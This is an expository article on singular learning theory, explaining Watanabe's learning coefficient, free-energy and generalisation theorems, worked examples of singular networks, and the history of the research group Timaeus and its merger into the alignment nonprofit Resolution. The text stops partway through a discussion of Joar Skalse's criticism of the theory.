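# Singular learning theory and Timaeus: how training data and architecture shape what neural networks learn

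## Background: redundant parameters and the origins of Timaeus

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. Since 2023 a small group of researchers, most of them at or around the nonprofit Timaeus, has used the theory to study how training data and architecture determine what a network learns. Their goal is AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including in situations that nobody could test beforehand. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a larger organisation, now called Resolution.

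The theory starts from the fact that a neural network's parameters are redundant, and more so at some settings than at others. Depending on the setting, one can change many parameters or hardly any without changing the network's predictions. Watanabe's results relate this unevenness to how well a model learns from data.

### A network as a statistical model

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A network may have a handful of them or many billions. The designer fixes the architecture in advance: the number of layers, the number of units in each, how they connect, and the nonlinear function that each unit applies. The architecture maps each list of parameters w to a function f(x, w) that turns inputs x into outputs.

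To do statistics with such a function one needs probabilities. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, take the network's output as the centre of a normal distribution over possible answers y, so that each w fixes a probability density p(y | x, w). A language model needs no such step, since its output already consists of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The loss then measures how badly a setting w fits the data:

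L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here the sum runs over the n training examples. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. With the normal distribution, the loss is half the average squared error plus a constant.

Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from random parameters, compute which direction reduces the loss on a small batch of examples, take a small step in that direction, and repeat many thousands of times. The result is one setting of w.

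A Bayesian statistician instead computes a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior. She starts with a prior φ(w), the distribution before any data arrive, and weights each setting by how well it fits the data. The posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n L(w)), where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the loss. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss become enormous differences in weight. With 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is lower by 0.01 has its posterior weight multiplied by about 22,000. To predict, she averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. She doesn't have to believe in the prior to do this. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, treats both the model and the prior as candidates that a person proposes and must then check against an unknown source of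 data.

The theorems of singular learning theory concern the Bayesian posterior, while the networks people care about are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In 2020, Murfet and colleagues listed as an open problem whether results about the posterior carry over to networks trained with SGD. Much of the later evidence bears on this question indirectly.

Generalisation usually means performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Watanabe measures it by the generalisation loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the training examples. A network that learned to read X-rays at one hospital generalises in this sense if it does well on that hospital's X-rays from next week. Doing well at another hospital, with different machines and patients, is out-of-distribution generalisation, which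 the first kind does not guarantee. Alignment depends mostly on this second kind. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and evaluation will extend to long real-world tasks, where the developers no longer control the inputs. Watanabe's main theorems cover the same-source case, and he refers to separate work for when the training and test distributions differ.

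It was a puzzle why deep neural networks generalise even to new data from the same source as their training data. Classical theory explains such generalisation by limits on what a model can fit, but large networks can fit almost anything, including random labels. Murfet and colleagues argued that the classical measures go wrong because networks fall outside the class of models for which much of statistics holds.

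### Regular and singular models

Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) defines a model as regular if the map from parameters to probability distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite everywhere, and as singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to a tiny step away from the parameters w. If the matrix is positive-definite, a step in any direction changes the predictions, but if it has an eigenvalue of zero, a step in some direction leaves them unchanged to leading order.

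A network with one input, two hidden units and four parameters is enough to break both conditions:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve through zero. Each b is the weight going into a hidden unit, and each a is the weight coming out.

Swapping the two units turns the setting (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (2, 1, 3, 0.5) into (3, 0.5, 2, 1), which computes the same function, so the map from parameters to functions is not one-to-one. This failure is fairly harmless because the two settings are far apart, each can lie at the bottom of its own round bowl in the loss, and a statistician can choose to study just one of them.

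If a₂ is zero, the second unit has no influence on the output, so b₂ can take any value, and the equivalent settings form a line instead of an isolated point. The derivative of f with respect to b₂ is zero along that line, so the Fisher information matrix has a row and a column of zeros. Likewise, if b₂ is zero, the unit's output is always zero and a₂ can take any value.

Suppose the data come from a function that needs only one unit, and the first unit already has the right weights. Then the perfect settings of the second unit are the two axes of the (a₂, b₂) plane, which form a cross. At the centre of the cross, the set is not a smooth curve. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, hence the name of the theory. Near the centre, the excess loss is proportional to a₂²b₂², so along the diagonal it rises with the fourth power of the distance from the centre instead of the square. Researchers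 call a direction degenerate if the loss along it stays flat or rises more slowly than quadratically.

The cross depends on both the data and the architecture. If the data had come from a function that can only be represented with both units, none of the best settings would have the second unit switched off, and there would be no cross. Timaeus built its whole programme on the way training data and architecture together shape the geometry.

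Redundancy is worse in larger networks than in the four-parameter toy. Many of them use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet and colleagues show that, as a result, the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network has a zero eigenvalue at every nontrivial setting of the weights. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular. So are many older, widely used statistical models, such as mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models.

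Singularity matters in practice because standard approximations are valid only without it. The Laplace approximation, for example, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. This works at the bottom of a round bowl, where the loss is nearly quadratic and the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose width shrinks as 1/√n in every direction, where n is the number of examples. The formula for the total weight under the curve divides by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On the cross that determinant is zero, so the formula divides by zero. More data does not help, because every setting along an arm still fits equally well.

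The error is large. In the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the points where the bowl a² + b² is below 0.0001 fill less than 0.01 percent of the area. For a²b², whose zeros form a cross, they fill about 5.6 percent, roughly 700 times as much. Nearly perfect settings are therefore far more plentiful around a cross than around the bottom of a bowl, and all of them contribute weight to the posterior.

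Counting parameters fails for the same reason. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, penalises a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n. By that rule, one should almost never choose a large network. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a mathematical mistake, because the BIC derives from the Laplace approximation, which doesn't hold for neural networks. The correct penalty replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller.

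They also tried to show the gap in experiments. One network had two inputs, five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 10.5. Their sampling gave values between 0.52 and 0.56. The rescaling freedom of five active units removes five directions and leaves 16, which alone would lower the coefficient only to 8. They took the difference as a sign that the loss is far from quadratic near the best settings. A sampler that explored badly could also have produced such low values, and they had no exact value to check against.

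Their test of the bell curve, known as the Laplace approximation, leaves a similar question open. They fitted small networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and treated only the last two layers, 18 parameters in all, as uncertain. The approximation's predictions had at least ten times the error of the alternatives, which included sampling from the posterior and using the single most probable setting. But the approximation also did very badly on the last layer alone, where the researchers had expected it to be sound, so something besides singularity probably contributed. The mathematical case against the approximation does not depend on this experiment.

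### From Watanabe's book to Resolution

Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, dates the theory's beginnings to the end of the twentieth century. To handle the crosses, he used a theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka, the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that puts them into a form one can calculate with. Watanabe set out the theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

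For a decade, singular learning theory had little effect on deep learning. Murfet and colleagues, a group at the University of Melbourne, wrote their 2020 paper to invite others to help change that. They acknowledged that exact learning coefficients were known only for small networks, and that nobody knew how to estimate the coefficient for a modern one.

Daniel Murfet, one of the two lead researchers on that paper, connected the theory to alignment and set the research agenda that Timaeus took up. A conference on singular learning theory and alignment took place in Berkeley in June and July 2023, followed by a retreat in Amsterdam in September. In October, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus, named after Plato's dialogue, with a $142,000 grant raised through the funding platform Manifund.

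Timaeus called its programme developmental interpretability. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, usually by analysing it after training has finished. The founders proposed to study how the structure forms during training, much as a developmental biologist follows an embryo. They bet that important structure appears in phase transitions, relatively abrupt changes that researchers could detect and locate, and perhaps use to keep dangerous capabilities or values from developing. They acknowledged that nobody knew how common such transitions were, or whether they made a good target for alignment. A reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had established that they occur outside toy models, since a sudden drop in the loss need not be a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The reply was that nobody had yet done so for Bayesian phase transitions,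 in which the posterior jumps from one region of parameter space to another.

By February 2025 Timaeus had grown from four people to eight, had about $2.5 million for the year, and reported that its measurements now worked on models with billions of parameters. The researchers had also widened their programme, and now described a chain in which training data affects the shape of the loss, which affects the course of training, which affects the algorithms inside the finished network. They hoped to interpret a model by working backwards along this chain, and eventually to steer what a model learns by choosing its data. They had also begun two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One examined whether the theory could distinguish memorised test answers from real generalisation. The other examined how far a model's weights can be compressed, which matters for preventing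 their theft.

This cooperation led to a merger in June 2026, when members of the institute's alignment team and of Timaeus launched a joint nonprofit called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. The founders include Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution, after discovering a formal-verification startup called Sequent that was about a month older. The new name refers both to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities.

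The organisation announced 160 million dollars from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July, Pirate Wires (2026) reported. The base grant is 108 million, and the other 52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. The staff was approaching 30 by August, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

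The sum is more than a thousand times what Timaeus started with, but it funds several lines of research, so it doesn't show how confident anyone is in singular learning theory. Resolution lists the theory as one part of its interest in learning theory, alongside work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, on game theory, on estimating the probability of rare failures, and on the "personas" that models adopt. Its founders say that all of these efforts could fail, and that success in any of them would give more confidence in aligned outcomes. They also expect that partial successes in different areas can fill each other's gaps. They say singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training and what to adjust, but the choice of which behaviour to aim for has to come from somewhere else.

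## The theorems: what the learning coefficient is and what it determines

Nearly perfect settings are more plentiful around a cross than at the bottom of a bowl. The learning coefficient, written λ, quantifies this difference by measuring how quickly the volume of such settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Watanabe proved that, given enough data, λ governs both a Bayesian model's complexity penalty and its prediction error on new examples.

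### Volume near the best settings

Let w₀ be a setting with the lowest possible expected loss on fresh data, and let K(w) be the excess loss of another setting w, meaning its expected loss minus that of w₀. Now draw a setting at random from the prior. The probability of hitting one with K(w) below a small threshold ε is the volume of nearly perfect settings, Vol(ε). As ε goes to zero, Watanabe shows, this volume behaves like

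Vol(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m, the multiplicity, adds a slowly varying correction that disappears when m is 1.

Four simple excess losses are enough to see the law at work. The parameters in each are uniform between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss K | Region where K < ε | Share of all settings | λ | m |
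|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | interval of half-width √ε | √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | interval of half-width ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | disc of radius √ε | (π/4) · ε | 1 | 1 |
| u²v² | cross | √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

Only the cross needs an integral. If u is within √ε of zero, every v qualifies. For larger |u|, v must lie within √ε/|u| of zero, and integrating these widths over u gives the logarithm.

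When ε drops from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the share of good settings falls by a factor of 100 in the two-dimensional bowl, 10 for w², about 7 for the cross and about 3 for w⁴. A low λ means good settings remain comparatively easy to find.

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) restates two rules for combining losses on separate parameters. When the losses are added, their coefficients add, and so do their multiplicities, less one. When the losses are multiplied, the product has the smaller of the two coefficients; if the coefficients are equal, the product keeps that value and the multiplicities add. Applying each rule to two copies of w² gives both two-parameter rows of the table. In the regular case, the loss is a bowl in d parameters, which is a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so one can read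 2λ as an effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) at a perfect setting is found by counting only the settings in a small neighbourhood around it. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the local ones, because the volume around the setting with the smallest coefficient eventually becomes much larger than the rest.

### How the proof gets rid of singularities

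Real losses rarely split into such convenient pieces. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* has an example from a neural network with three parameters:

K(a, b, c) = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

The parameters interact in K, so neither rule applies until we change coordinates using Hironaka's resolution of singularities. Near every perfect setting, K is then a product of even powers of the new coordinates, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates is one-to-one except at the perfect settings, where it may replace a single point with a whole line or surface.

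A change of coordinates also stretches volume, so the calculation must include the stretching factor. If a coordinate u appears in K with the power 2k and in the stretching factor with the power h, it contributes the candidate value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it.

For the round bowl u² + v², substituting u = s and v = st turns the loss into s²(1 + t²) and stretches areas by |s|. Since 1 + t² is never zero, only s gives a candidate, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. For the entangled example, substituting c = ab(bz − 1) turns K into a²b⁴(1 + z²) and stretches volumes by |a|b². The candidate from a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the one from b is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. This substitution covers only part of the space, but the other three that Watanabe uses give no lower candidate. So λ is 3/4, half its value in a regular model with three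 parameters. Every resolution of the same loss gives the same λ and m.

The new coordinates also let Watanabe treat real, noisy training sets and not only their average. The loss on a finite training set fluctuates around the expected loss, and the proof requires comparing the size of this fluctuation with √K. At a perfect setting both are zero, so their ratio is undefined. In the new coordinates the ratio is defined everywhere, and for large n it behaves like a random function with a normal distribution.

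### The free energy

Write Lₙ(w) for the average loss on the n training examples. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight before normalisation:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

Equivalently, it is minus the log probability that the model, averaged over its prior φ, gave to the training data before seeing them. A statistician choosing between models this way takes the one with the lowest free energy. Watanabe's first theorem is

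Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

A rough argument gives the middle terms. A setting with excess loss K has its weight scaled by about exp(−nK), so only settings with K below roughly 1/n keep significant weight. By the volume law, these settings make up a share of about n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of that share gives the two terms. The same formula holds for a single region of parameter space with its own loss and coefficient, so the region that holds most of the posterior can change as n grows.

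For a regular model, where λ is d/2 and m is 1, this reduces to the BIC with one difference. The BIC uses the lowest training loss that any setting achieves, while the theorem uses the training loss at w₀, the setting that is best on fresh data. The theorem still holds with the lowest training loss in its place, because n times the gap between the two losses stays bounded. However, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* advises against this substitution for singular models, where n times the gap, though bounded, is much larger than the d/2 of a regular model.

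Watanabe (1999) proved an early version of this result in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* and noted that 2λ is smaller than the number of parameters in models such as neural networks. His later versions cover the free energy of an individual random data set and some models in which no parameter setting reproduces the true source exactly.

### Prediction error

The second theorem concerns the generalisation loss Gₙ of a model that predicts by averaging over its posterior. Averaged over possible training sets,

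E[Gₙ] = L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms

L(w₀) is the lowest loss possible with this model. λ/n is the extra loss from learning from n examples instead of knowing w₀.

The first theorem suggests the second. The expected generalisation loss after n examples equals the expected rise in free energy when the next example is added, and the λ log n term rises by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. This is not a proof, because the bounded term in the free energy could in principle fluctuate from one n to the next. Watanabe proves the second theorem separately.

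In a regular model the extra loss is d/(2n), so a network with a billion parameters would need at least billions of examples for the formula to give a useful guarantee. A network with a small λ would need far fewer examples.

However, the formula applies only to a learner that averages over its whole posterior, while an engineer ends up with a single set of weights. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) shows that predicting with a single random draw from the posterior gives an expected extra loss of (λ + ν)/n. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log probabilities of the data vary from one posterior draw to another. In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has twice the expected extra loss of averaging over the posterior. In singular models, λ and ν generally differ. As of *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*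 (2009), nobody knew how ν relates to the theory of singularities.

ν also controls overfitting in the everyday sense. The Bayesian learner's loss on its own training data is L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n on average. Subtracting this from the generalisation loss leaves a gap of 2ν/n, in which λ doesn't appear at all. A low λ therefore promises a low error on new data, but it does not by itself promise that training and test losses will lie close together. On the other hand, ν has the practical advantage that one can compute it from the training data and the posterior without knowing the true source.

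λ again drops out of the formula if we predict with the single setting that fits the training data best. The extra loss then depends on the largest value that the random fluctuation reaches on the set of perfect settings. A larger set gives more chances to fit noise, so the redundancy that helps the Bayesian average can hurt the best fit. SGD produces neither a posterior draw nor an exact best fit, so none of these formulas applies to it directly.

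In the Bayesian setting, the predictions match measured errors closely. In a simulation with four models of increasing size, Watanabe's formula predicted errors of 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034, and the measured averages were 0.0284, 0.0308, 0.0330 and 0.0350. The measured errors are 3 to 5 percent higher, as expected from a formula that leaves out smaller terms.

### The same unit with different data

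The architecture alone does not determine λ. An example is a network with one hidden unit, y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, where the noise has variance one and the prior is positive around all the parameter settings in question.

If the true function is zero, the data are pure noise and the perfect settings form the cross again, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A general formula in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the same values for this case.

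Now let the true function be 2·tanh(x). Only two settings of (a, b) reproduce it exactly, (2, 1) and its mirror image (−2, −1). Near each one, changing a alters the function differently from changing b, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The model is therefore locally regular, with m = 1 and λ = 1. This λ is twice the previous one, although the network and prior are the same.

The activation function matters as well. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a unit that raises its input to a power r, so that it computes a·(bx)^r. If the true function is zero, λ is 1/(2r), and otherwise it is 1/2. With r = 2 the comparison looks like this:

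| Unit | True function | λ | Leading error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·tanh(bx) | zero | 1/2 | 0.0005 |
| a·tanh(bx) | a nonzero tanh unit | 1 | 0.001 |
| a·(bx)² | zero | 1/4 | 0.00025 |
| a·(bx)² | a nonzero multiple of x² | 1/2 | 0.0005 |

The errors are in units of the loss, which is half the mean squared error. All four networks have two parameters. The squaring unit has lower coefficients partly because it can compute only multiples of x², and the single number ab² determines which multiple, whereas tanh units with different b have different shapes.

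At this sample size, the multiplicity noticeably changes the free energy. For the tanh unit on pure noise, the learning coefficient adds ½ log 1,000 ≈ 3.5 and the multiplicity subtracts log log 1,000 ≈ 1.9, which leaves about 1.5. On the nonzero function, the corresponding total is 6.9. Both totals leave out the unknown bounded term, which could easily be as large as the 1.5.

### What the theorems assume

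Watanabe's proofs assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Overlapping passages from the same document violate this assumption, as does data that the model influenced, such as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions.

The theorems also assume that the parameters lie in a bounded region and that the loss is an analytic function of them, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Boundedness rules out cases such as fitting a·sin(bx) with an unlimited frequency b, where a best fit to the data may not exist. This restricts little in practice, because trained weights are finite. Tanh and the smooth activation functions of many modern networks are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero, so it needs separate arguments. Kurumadani cites one such argument, a 2025 derivation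 by the mathematician Aoyagi, who found many of the known coefficients.

The prior has to be positive at the perfect settings, or vanish there in a controlled way. λ is the same for every smooth positive prior. Statisticians sometimes use Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and is therefore zero at singularities. With this prior λ is at least d/2, so the benefit of singularity disappears.

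Real networks are most likely to break the theory's assumption about the true source. The simplest version assumes realisability, which means that some setting of the network reproduces the source exactly. No one believes that a language model can do this for human writing. Watanabe uses a weaker condition called relatively finite variance. It concerns the difference in log probability between the optimum w₀ and a setting w, measured on each example. The average square of this difference must be at most a constant times K(w), its plain average. A setting that is nearly as good as the optimum on average must therefore make nearly the same predictions.

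Every realisable model and every regular model meets this condition, but a model that is both unrealisable and singular generally does not. For example, a network too small to learn both French and German might do equally well overall by learning either. The two resulting networks would have the same loss but disagree on almost every sentence. K would then be zero where the squared difference is not, so the inequality would fail. Watanabe says that the free energy behaves differently in such cases and refers to separate work on them. Large networks trained on text are certainly singular and probably unrealisable, so the theorems do not justify applying the formulas to them.

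Finally, the theorems describe the limit where n goes to infinity while the network stays fixed, and they give no minimum n for the results to apply. *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (Watanabe and Amari, 2003) studies what can go wrong before that limit. In its setup, the true function lies near a singularity but not on it, at a distance K of order 1/n. For the tanh unit at n = 1,000, this would be a true signal about 4 or 5 percent as strong as the noise. If each hidden unit has at most three input weights, some such functions give a larger error than a regular model of the same size. With more than three, the error is always smaller than the regular model's. So for the one-input tanh unit, a faint signal may well be harder to learn than either row of the table suggests, until there is enough data to distinguish it clearly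 from zero.

### Values that mathematicians have worked out

Finding the learning coefficient λ exactly requires resolving a model's singularities by hand. Researchers have done this for models including mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models, several kinds of matrix factorisation and a few families of neural networks. For other models, they estimate λ by sampling.

The classic result, by Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), is for reduced-rank regression, where a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A. When both matrices are d × d and the true function is zero, Kurumadani quotes the exact learning coefficient λ as 3d²/8 for even d and (3d² + 1)/8 for odd d. For d = 10, this gives λ = 37.5. A naive count of the network's 200 parameters would give 100, and counting only the 100 entries of the product AB, which determines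 the network's output, would give 50.

λ is lower still because of the shape of the set where AB = 0. That set has many pieces, which differ in the ranks of A and B. The biggest piece consists of pairs in which both matrices have rank 5. It has 125 dimensions, which leaves 75 directions in which the loss rises, so λ is 75/2 = 37.5. Most of the volume lies near this piece rather than near the obvious solution, where A and B are both zero. If the true matrix is invertible instead, A and B must both have full rank, and λ is 50.

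Aoyagi later extended the calculation to linear networks of any depth. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coefficients stay bounded as the depth grows. Adding linear layers can therefore increase the number of parameters without limit, while the predicted Bayesian error stays bounded.

The learning coefficient λ is harder to determine for nonlinear networks. Kurumadani derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The bound depends on how many hidden units the true function doesn't need. To find what these superfluous units contribute, one counts terms in the power series of the activation function, starting with the lowest degree. The degrees of the counted terms can add up to at most the number of input weights on the superfluous units, and if only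 part of the last term fits, that fraction is counted. The number of terms also has a limit, set by the number of output weights on those units. The units contribute half the resulting count to the bound on λ.

For tanh, with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the terms have sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, with one term of each size. A hundred hidden units allow a total size of 100, which is exactly the sum of the ten terms from 1 to 19. So λ is 5, in a network with 200 parameters. Quadrupling the number of units only doubles λ. For this one-input case, the bound agrees with Aoyagi's earlier exact value. With swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound for the same network is slightly higher, about 5.2. With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high. For the linear network above, it is 50 instead of 37.5.

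Figures like a coefficient of 5 for 200 parameters make the theory attractive, but they also invite suspicion. The calculation relies on terms up to x¹⁹, and an ordinary data set may be far too small to reveal their effects. The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a similar objection in nearly the same setting, a network with one hidden layer learning the zero function. It compares looking for the singularity that controls generalisation to asking for the polynomial degree of a function, which makes sense for polynomials but not for functions that only resemble them. The post accepts that the theory works perfectly in the limit, but argues that the limit is a poor guide for networks with non-polynomial activations and even a moderately large number of parameters. Kurumadani's bound does not answer this objection, because the bound also concerns the limit.

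When the true function needs the whole network, the known coefficients are much closer to half the parameter count. Cullen and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring units. With N inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, they find λ = H(N + M − 1)/2 for a typical true function, as long as this doesn't exceed half the dimension of the space of functions these networks can compute. Each hidden unit has N + M weights, so the formula is half the parameter count after subtracting one per unit for the freedom to scale the input weights up and the output weights down. They believe theirs is the first closed formula for any nonlinear network, but Kurumadani's account of Aoyagi's work on tanh and ReLU contradicts this.

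Graziani reaches a similar conclusion for polynomial networks of any depth and also finds where it fails. The functions that such a network can compute form a curved surface, which may cross itself or have cusps. Graziani proves that λ falls below its usual value at cusps but not at crossings. At a crossing, several settings of the weights produce the same function, but around each one the loss curves upward in every direction except those that only rescale the weights, as it does at ordinary points. At a cusp, some other changes to the weights have almost no effect on the function. In all these results, the large reductions in λ occur when the network is degenerate at the true function, which is typically simpler than the functions the network could express.

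The result closest to current engineering practice is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and trains only a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. This product has the same form as in reduced-rank regression, and Ferry and colleagues show that λ has the same value, provided that every relevant low-rank correction affects the output. If some do not, more pairs of B and A become equivalent and λ can fall. Whether a correction affects the output depends on which signals reach the layer and how sensitive the output is to changes there, both of which depend on the frozen network and the data. In numerical experiments with transformers, the architecture behind language models, and with simpler networks, they found that these conditions varied strongly from layer to layer. Their analysis treats the frozen network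 as approximately linear in the correction, which is reasonable only while the correction stays small. Within that approximation, identical adapters attached to different layers of the same model can have different learning coefficients.

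## Phases of learning, and whether the theory explains generalisation

A network can often solve a task in several ways, some crude and some accurate. Each way occupies its own region of parameter space, with its own loss and its own learning coefficient λ. A phase is a region of this kind that can hold most of the posterior. Its free energy is roughly

n · loss + λ log n

The phase with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior. If a different phase comes to dominate as n grows, researchers call the change a Bayesian phase transition.

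### Why simple solutions come first

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, subtract one free energy from another to get the odds between two phases:

log (weight of A / weight of B) ≈ n · (loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A) · log n

Suppose phase A has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 10, while phase B has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 60. B predicts slightly better, but its parameters must be set much more precisely.

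| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Dominant phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 704 | A |
| 5,000 | 1,585 | 1,961 | A |
| 20,000 | 6,099 | 6,394 | A |
| 54,500 | 16,459 | 16,459 | tie |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 29,691 | B |

With n = 1,000 examples, B gains 10 units from its better predictions but incurs a penalty of 345 for its higher λ. The gain grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only in proportion to log n, so B eventually overtakes A, near n = 54,500.

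The same sum is easier to picture in bits. Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of more bits it takes to specify a setting with half the excess loss. Bringing the excess loss down to about 1/n takes log₂ n halvings, or almost 16 at the crossing. That takes about 157 bits for A and 944 for B. By then, B's better predictions have saved 787 bits, which equals the difference between those two figures.

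The switch is fairly abrupt, since near the crossing another thousand examples multiply the odds in favour of B by almost 9,000. The exact location of the crossing is uncertain, because the losses in the formula are training losses, which vary from sample to sample. If the difference between the log probabilities that A and B give to an example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the crossing can easily move by 2,600 examples in either direction. The overall size of the two regions matters less, because it affects only the bounded term. If A filled a thousand times as much of the prior as B, the crossing would come only about 760 examples later.

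Data and architecture can move the crossing much further. If a different mix of training data doubled B's advantage in loss to 0.02, the crossing would come near n = 25,350. An architecture that halved the gap in λ from 50 to 25 would have the same effect.

If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one, with the lower λ, is more probable. Ignoring smaller terms, a gap of 1 in λ gives it odds of about 1,000 to 1 at n = 1,000 and a million to 1 at n = 1,000,000. Wang and Murfet, following Watanabe, call this internal model selection because it compares solutions within a single model.

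The theory does not require the more accurate solution to have the higher λ. If B had both the lower loss and the lower λ, it would dominate from the start and there would be no transition. The formula for a single phase also requires the phase to surround a local minimum of the loss, since otherwise the posterior would drift out of it towards better settings. A phase with more than the minimum loss cannot reproduce the data source exactly, so it must also satisfy relatively finite variance.

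Small models do behave roughly like this. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introductory series on the theory, used it to explain phase transitions in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where the posterior may favour a solution with one active unit over one with two. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, varied the weight of the data instead of the amount, multiplying the log likelihood by a factor β that runs from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the ordinary posterior). Plummer studied a mixture of two normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, a reduced-rank regression and an overparameterised network. In all three, quantities that summarise the solution, such as |μ| in the mixture, changed rapidly over a narrow range of β, and their fluctuations peaked there. Physicists see the same pattern at a phase transition. With finite data there is no true jump, and Plummer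 describes the behaviour only as phase-transition-like.

### The proposed explanation of generalisation

The theory's explanation of generalisation starts with the architecture, which fixes the map from parameters to functions and therefore how much of parameter space each function takes up. A function that needs only part of the network takes up a lot of space, because the unused parameters can vary without changing it. The data determine which functions have a low loss. The posterior trades loss against λ, so among functions that fit equally well, those with a low λ get most of the weight. By Watanabe's second theorem, a low λ also means a low expected error on new data from the same source. The explanation also assumes that SGD finds the solutions with high posterior weight, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

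This account makes it less puzzling that large networks generalise even though they can fit random labels. The ability to fit any labels depends only on the architecture, whereas λ also depends on the data. Capacity that the data don't require adds little to λ. For example, the tanh network with a hundred hidden units has a λ of 5 when the true function is zero, although it could also express functions that need all its units.

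But the account explains generalisation only if the functions that are true of the world also have a low λ, and nothing so far implies that they do.

### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that, for this reason, the theory cannot explain generalisation. He compares a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a neural network of 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The polynomial should predict new points very badly, while the network predicts new images well. An explanation of generalisation should account for why the two differ. A commenter objected that polynomial regression also often improves as one adds terms beyond the number of data points, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds.

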